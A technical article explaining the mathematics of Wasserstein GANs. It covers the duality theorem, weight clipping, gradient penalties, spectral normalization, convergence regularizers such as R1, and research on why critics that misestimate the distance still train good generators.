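W(P, Q) = the minimum of E‖x − y‖ over all ways of pairing samples x from P with samples y from Q.

Searching over all pairings is impractical for images. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality turns the minimum into a maximum over functions:

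W(P, Q) = the maximum of E f(x) − E f(y) over all f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

The maximum cannot exceed the minimum because, for any pairing and any such f, the difference E f(x) − E f(y) is the average of f(x) − f(y) over the pairs, and each term is at most ‖x − y‖. Without the Lipschitz condition there would be no maximum, because multiplying f by 10 would multiply the difference by 10.

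To see that the two are equal, start from the general duality theorem for linear programs. It states that W is the maximum of E φ(x) + E ψ(y) over all pairs of functions with φ(x) + ψ(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖ everywhere. For a given φ, the best choice of ψ is the c-transform,

φᶜ(y) = the minimum over x of ‖x − y‖ − φ(x).

This function, h, is a minimum of functions with Lipschitz constant 1, so its own constant is at most 1. The best partner for h is its c-transform, −h, because ‖x − y‖ − h(y) is never less than −h(x) and equals it at y = x. Neither replacement lowers the total, so restricting the maximization to pairs (f, −f) with f 1-Lipschitz leaves the maximum unchanged. The Lipschitz condition therefore arises because the cost of moving probability is a distance.

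For the two point masses with θ > 0, the best function is f(x) = −x, which gives f(0) − f(θ) = θ. In a Wasserstein GAN, a network called the critic serves as f. It outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, and the generator moves its samples in the direction that raises the score. If the critic's Lipschitz constant is at most K instead of 1, the maximum is K · W, which only rescales the generator's gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues updated the critic five times for every generator update to keep it close to the maximum.

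### Weight clipping

To limit the critic's Lipschitz constant, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped its weights to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after every update. All critics with weights in this range share a Lipschitz bound K that depends on the architecture. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" but kept it because it was simple and already worked well.

If clipping keeps every entry of a 512 × 512 weight matrix between −0.01 and 0.01, the matrix's spectral norm can reach 512 × 0.01 = 5.12, but only if the matrix has rank one, which means that its output depends on a single direction of the input. If the matrix stretches all directions equally, its norm is at most 0.01 × √512 ≈ 0.23. A critic can therefore have steep slopes only by discarding most of its input. Consistent with this, Miyato and colleagues found that a few large singular values dominated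 the first five layers of a critic trained with clipping.

In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) tested weight clipping on artificial data sets. They fixed the generated distribution as the real one plus Gaussian noise and trained the critic to its optimum. Clipped critics learned very simple functions that missed much of the shape of the data, and most of their weights ended up at the ends of the permitted range. In a 12-layer critic, gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Batch normalization reduced these problems, but very deep critics still often failed to converge.

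### The gradient penalty

Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with an extra term in the critic's loss:

λ · E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²], with λ = 10.

They choose x̂ at random on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one. The method is known as WGAN-GP.

The penalty pushes the gradient norm toward 1, rather than only keeping it from exceeding 1, because of a property of the best critic f. Suppose the pairing of real and generated samples with the smallest average distance matches a real sample x with a generated sample y. Then f(x) − f(y) = ‖x − y‖. Since f can never rise faster than at rate 1, it must rise at exactly that rate all the way from y to x, so its gradient on that line is the unit vector pointing from y to x. Finding this pairing is the original problem, so the penalty uses lines between random pairs instead.

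One can also penalize only slopes above 1. In Gulrajani and colleagues' comparison, the two-sided penalty gave the better score in 100 trials and the one-sided penalty in 77, which they did not consider significant. (These numbers add up to 177, although they report testing 174 architectures.)

The penalty does not guarantee a constant of 1. In the point-mass example, a linear critic with slope s maximizes |θ|s − λ(s − 1)², so its best slope is 1 + |θ|/(2λ). With λ = 10, this is 1.05 for θ = 1 but 3 for θ = 40. The critic can also be steep anywhere off the random lines, where the penalty is not applied. The penalty adds computation, because training has to differentiate a gradient. It is also incompatible with batch normalization, which makes the score of one image depend on the others in the batch.

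Spectral normalization constrains the critic everywhere by dividing each layer's weights by an estimate of their spectral norm. Miyato and colleagues argue that this makes it more stable than the gradient penalty, which covers only the region between current samples, and that region moves whenever the generator changes. However, they estimate the norm from the convolution kernel reshaped into a matrix, so the true Lipschitz constant of a convolutional layer can exceed 1.

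### Scores from 2017 and 2018

The early experiments mostly used two measures of image quality. The Inception score is high if a pretrained classifier assigns confident labels to individual images and varied labels to the whole set. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the classifier's internal features on real and generated images, and lower values are better.

Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random combinations of depth, width, activation and normalization, and trained each on 32 × 32-pixel ImageNet images. With WGAN-GP, 189 of them reached an Inception score above 5 and 109 scored above 7, compared with 42 and 6 for an ordinary GAN. They note that they chose the range of architectures to show where their method succeeds. On architectures that already suited ordinary GANs, WGAN-GP was slower and quality was about the same, but it made other architectures trainable, including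 one with 101 layers. A residual network trained with WGAN-GP reached an Inception score of 7.86 on CIFAR-10, the best at the time for a model trained without labels.

Miyato and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a more varied collection of photographs. In the table, "ordinary" means the original discriminator loss, and the hinge loss stops rewarding the discriminator for pushing its scores beyond 1 or −1. All rows use the same kind of plain convolutional network except the last, which uses a residual network.

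| Limit on the discriminator | Loss | CIFAR-10: Inception score | CIFAR-10: FID | STL-10: Inception score | STL-10: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | – | 11.24 | 7.8 | 26.08 | 7.9 |
| Weight clipping | Ordinary | 6.41 | 42.6 | 7.57 | 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty | Wasserstein | 6.68 | 40.2 | 8.42 | 55.1 |
| Gradient penalty | Ordinary | 6.93 | 37.7 | – | – |
| Orthogonality penalty | Ordinary | 7.40 | 29.0 | 8.56 | 46.7 |
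| Spectral normalization | Ordinary | 7.42 | 29.3 | 8.28 | 53.1 |
| Spectral normalization | Hinge | 7.58 | 25.5 | – | – |
| Spectral normalization, residual network | Hinge | 8.22 | 21.7 | 9.10 | 40.1 |

The orthogonality penalty did about as well as spectral normalization on CIFAR-10, and better on STL-10 for the same number of updates. It did worse when Miyato and colleagues widened the discriminator's last layers, possibly because it forces the network to use every direction, including unhelpful ones.

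Spectral normalization also worked at high learning rates where WGAN-GP failed. On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, GANs without normalization collapsed early. Spectrally normalized GANs kept improving after GANs with the orthogonality penalty had levelled off.

The best results in the table come from models trained without the Wasserstein loss. With the same gradient penalty, the ordinary loss did slightly better than the Wasserstein loss on CIFAR-10. This is hard to explain if the constraint helps only because it makes the critic measure the Wasserstein distance.

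### Training can circle around the solution

A good distance is also no guarantee that the two networks will settle down. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, study the point masses at 0 and θ with a linear critic ψx, whose Lipschitz constant is |ψ|. The Wasserstein objective is then −ψθ. If both networks take very small gradient steps, θ changes at the rate ψ and ψ changes at the rate −θ, so

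θ² + ψ² stays constant.

The pair (θ, ψ) moves in a circle around the solution θ = ψ = 0 and never reaches it. When the generated sample reaches 0, the critic is at its steepest and pushes the sample past it. With simultaneous steps of a fixed size h, each step multiplies θ² + ψ² by 1 + h², so the pair spirals outwards.

Limiting |ψ| to 1 makes the circle smaller but does not stop the motion. From θ = 5 and ψ = 0, the critic's slope soon reaches −1 and stays there until θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots to −1. From then on, the pair (θ, ψ) circles at radius 1.

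Training the critic to its optimum before every generator step would avoid this, but in practice the critic gets only a few updates per step. These are not enough near the solution, because the best slope jumps from −1 to 1 when θ changes sign, while the gradient used to update the slope is proportional to θ and almost zero. The WGAN-GP penalty also pulls the slope towards 1 or −1 even when θ is exactly 0, so the critic pushes a perfect generator away from the data.

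Mescheder and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing any slope at all. With the penalty (γ/2)ψ², the slope changes at the rate −θ − γψ, and θ obeys

θ″ + γθ′ + θ = 0,

the equation of a spring with friction. It comes to rest at 0 for every γ > 0, without oscillating once γ is at least 2. For real networks, they apply the penalty (γ/2) · E‖∇D(x)‖² either to real samples, which they call R1, or to generated ones, which they call R2. They prove that training with either converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. The theorem does not cover training from a random start. In their experiments, R1 made it possible to train on all of ImageNet and on faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, while GANs without regularization soon produced only a few kinds of image.

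R1 pushes the slope at the data towards 0 and does not constrain it elsewhere, so it does not impose a Lipschitz constant of 1. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has also worked well in practice, but their example does not explain why.

### Penalties help other losses too

The argument about flat objectives applies to a version of the GAN that few people use. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (*Many Paths to Equilibrium*, 2017) point out that the code for the first GAN paper already had the generator minimize −log D(G(z)) instead of log(1 − D(G(z))). Both losses decrease as D(G(z)) increases, but their gradients are very different.

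For example, let the real samples be Gaussian around 0 and the generated ones Gaussian around 10, both with standard deviation 1. The best discriminator is D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) with the score s(x) = 50 − 10x. At x = 10, D is about 2 × 10⁻²². The original loss has a gradient of size 10 · D there, which is practically zero. The alternative has a gradient of size 10 · (1 − D), almost exactly 10, and a descent step moves the sample towards the real data.

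Fedus and colleagues tested this on distributions that do not overlap by placing the real data on a line in a higher-dimensional space and starting the generator on a different line. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives no useful gradient in this case, but an ordinary GAN with the alternative loss still moved the generated line onto the real one. The fit was poorer in high dimensions, and adding a gradient penalty improved it.

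They then trained on coloured digits, faces and CIFAR-10, with 27 settings for each model. Gradient penalties made ordinary GANs less sensitive to the settings and tended to improve their best results. With one discriminator update per generator update, these GANs performed about as well as WGAN-GP did with five. WGAN-GP scored best on the digits and CIFAR-10 under a separately trained Wasserstein critic, but this measure resembles the loss that WGAN-GP minimizes.

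### Critics that misjudge the distance

Wasserstein GANs may not work by minimizing the Wasserstein distance, since critics that estimate it better do not always produce better generators. *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin, 2019) compared clipping and the gradient penalty with a method that computes the c-transform directly. For each generated sample y in a batch, this method takes the minimum of ‖x − y‖ − φ(x) over the real samples x in the batch, so the critic φ needs no Lipschitz constraint. It gave the most accurate estimates of the distance, but not the best images.

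In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) used a linear program to compute the exact Wasserstein distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which was 41.21. They then trained a WGAN-GP critic on the two sets for 300,000 updates, far more than a critic gets between generator updates in a GAN. They divided the critic's estimate of the distance by the critic's steepest slope they could find, and the result was about a tenth of the exact distance in every setting they tried.

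Both sets come from the same collection, which may weaken this result. If they are random samples of it, the distributions behind them are identical and their true distance is 0, so a critic's small estimate is too low for the samples but closer to the distance between the distributions. A second experiment avoids this problem by using two dimensions, where 1,000 samples are enough for an accurate distance. There, the distance at the end of training was still 6.9 times the critic's normalized estimate.

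Stanczuk and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the c-transform on photographs of faces, using a more modern architecture. The c-transform estimated the distance between batches very accurately but produced blurred faces. The gradient penalty produced realistic faces, although it estimated the distance badly and its loss did not fall as the images improved. Arjovsky et al. and Gulrajani et al. had both presented a loss that tracks image quality as a benefit of the method.

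They give three reasons why an accurate estimate can be harmful. The first is that the distance between two batches is a poor estimate of the distance between the distributions. For batches of n samples in d dimensions, the error shrinks only as n^(−1/d). They estimate that two batches from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian would need more than 10²⁰ samples for the measured distance between them to fall to 0.1.

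Minimizing the distance between batches can also favour the wrong generator. Suppose the real data are the three corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and each batch contains one real and one generated sample. A perfect generator picks corners at random and has an average distance of 2/3. A generator that always returns the centre of the triangle, which is not a real data point, has a distance of 0.58. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same effect with images. A set of cluster centres, which look like blurred averages, was closer to real batches than other real images were.

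The remaining reason is the pixel distance, which would be a problem even if the estimate were perfect. A blurred picture can be closer to a photograph in Euclidean distance than a sharp picture whose contents are slightly shifted, just as the white line is farther from its shifted copy than from a black image.

These results show that a good estimate is neither necessary nor sufficient for good images, but not that it always makes the images worse. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (2021), which also uses the c-transform, reports both accurate estimates and competitive generators.

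### Keeping the gradient informative

A different explanation is that the constraint makes the discriminator's gradient useful whichever loss is used. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) argues that without it, the best discriminator's gradient at a generated sample usually contains no information about where the real data are. The best ordinary discriminator at a point x is q(x)/(q(x) + p(x)), where q and p are the densities of real and generated samples, so its value depends only on the densities at x. In regions with neither kind of sample, any value is equally good, so the slope there is arbitrary. In experiments on artificial data with a least-squares GAN, whose discriminator is also unconstrained, the gradients looked random.

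A Lipschitz limit links the scores at distant points. Return to the point masses at 0 and θ, and apply the original GAN loss to a score s with D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If s has Lipschitz constant at most 1, the scores at 0 and θ can differ by at most |θ|. The best discriminator sets them to |θ|/2 and −|θ|/2, and the score must then change at rate 1 all the way between them. The objective becomes

−2 log(1 + e^(−|θ|/2)),

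which rises smoothly from −1.39 at θ = 0 to −0.95 at |θ| = 1 and −0.16 at |θ| = 5. The constraint alone has removed the flatness, without the Wasserstein loss. For large |θ| this objective levels off, but the alternative generator loss avoids that.

The limit also keeps gradients from becoming too large. In the example with two Gaussians, the best score has slope 10 when the standard deviation is 1 and slope 1,000 when it is 0.1. Miyato and colleagues give the same reason for using spectral normalization with ordinary losses, noting that the gradient of the best score, log q(x) − log p(x), can be unbounded.

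This account fits the evidence better than the original one. It explains why gradient penalties and spectral normalization improve training with several losses, and why a critic can train a good generator while estimating the distance poorly. But it does not explain convergence. A critic with slope 1 gives the point at θ the correct direction toward 0, yet can still push it past 0. The point can settle at 0 only if the critic flattens near the data, which R1 encourages.

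### The generator's own constant

The generator is also a function with a Lipschitz constant, and a small one prevents it from producing clearly separate kinds of sample. Suppose the noise z is a single standard Gaussian number, and half of the real data lie near −5 and half near 5. A continuous generator that produces both kinds has to cross the gap of 10 between them. If at most 1% of its samples may fall in the gap, it has to do so within an interval of z that has a probability of 1%. Near z = 0, where the Gaussian density is 0.4, such an interval is about 0.025 wide, so the slope must reach 10/0.025 = 400. Halving the permitted share of samples in the gap doubles the required slope.

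Adding noise dimensions does not stop a generator from placing samples in the gap between two modes. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a set contains half of the noise distribution, the points outside it but within a small distance w have a probability of at least about 0.4w, in any number of dimensions. A generator with Lipschitz constant L can map two noise points to opposite sides of a gap of width g only if they are at least g/L apart. If half of the noise maps to one side, at least about 0.4g/L of the samples therefore fall in the gap. Salmona and colleagues proved in 2022 that such generators need a large Lipschitz constant to fit well-separated modes.

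Making the generator this steep reduces the Wasserstein distance only slightly. With a slope of 40, about 10% of the samples are spread across the gap, at an average distance of 2.5 from the nearer mode. They add only 0.25 to the Wasserstein distance, while the modes are 10 apart. Limiting the generator's Lipschitz constant to stabilize training therefore restricts what it can produce, whereas limiting the critic's does not do so directly.

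Diffusion models turn noise into an image over many steps, so each step can have a small Lipschitz constant even if the whole map has a large one. Ten steps with constant 2 can together stretch distances by a factor of 1,024. A model that does the same in a single step needs a constant of at least 1,024 for that step.

### Zero-centred penalties in newer models

More recent designs still limit the discriminator's gradient but no longer use the Wasserstein distance. R3GAN, which Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues presented in 2025 as a simplified modern GAN, uses both the R1 and R2 gradient penalties. Its loss depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a real and a generated image.

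Adversarial losses also help speed up diffusion models. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) start from a trained video diffusion model and train it further against a discriminator, so that it generates a video in one step instead of many. Differentiating a gradient is impractical in a network of that size, so they replace R1 with the squared change in the discriminator's score when they add Gaussian noise of small standard deviation σ to a real sample. Averaged over the noise, this is approximately σ²‖∇D(x)‖², the R1 penalty up to a constant factor.
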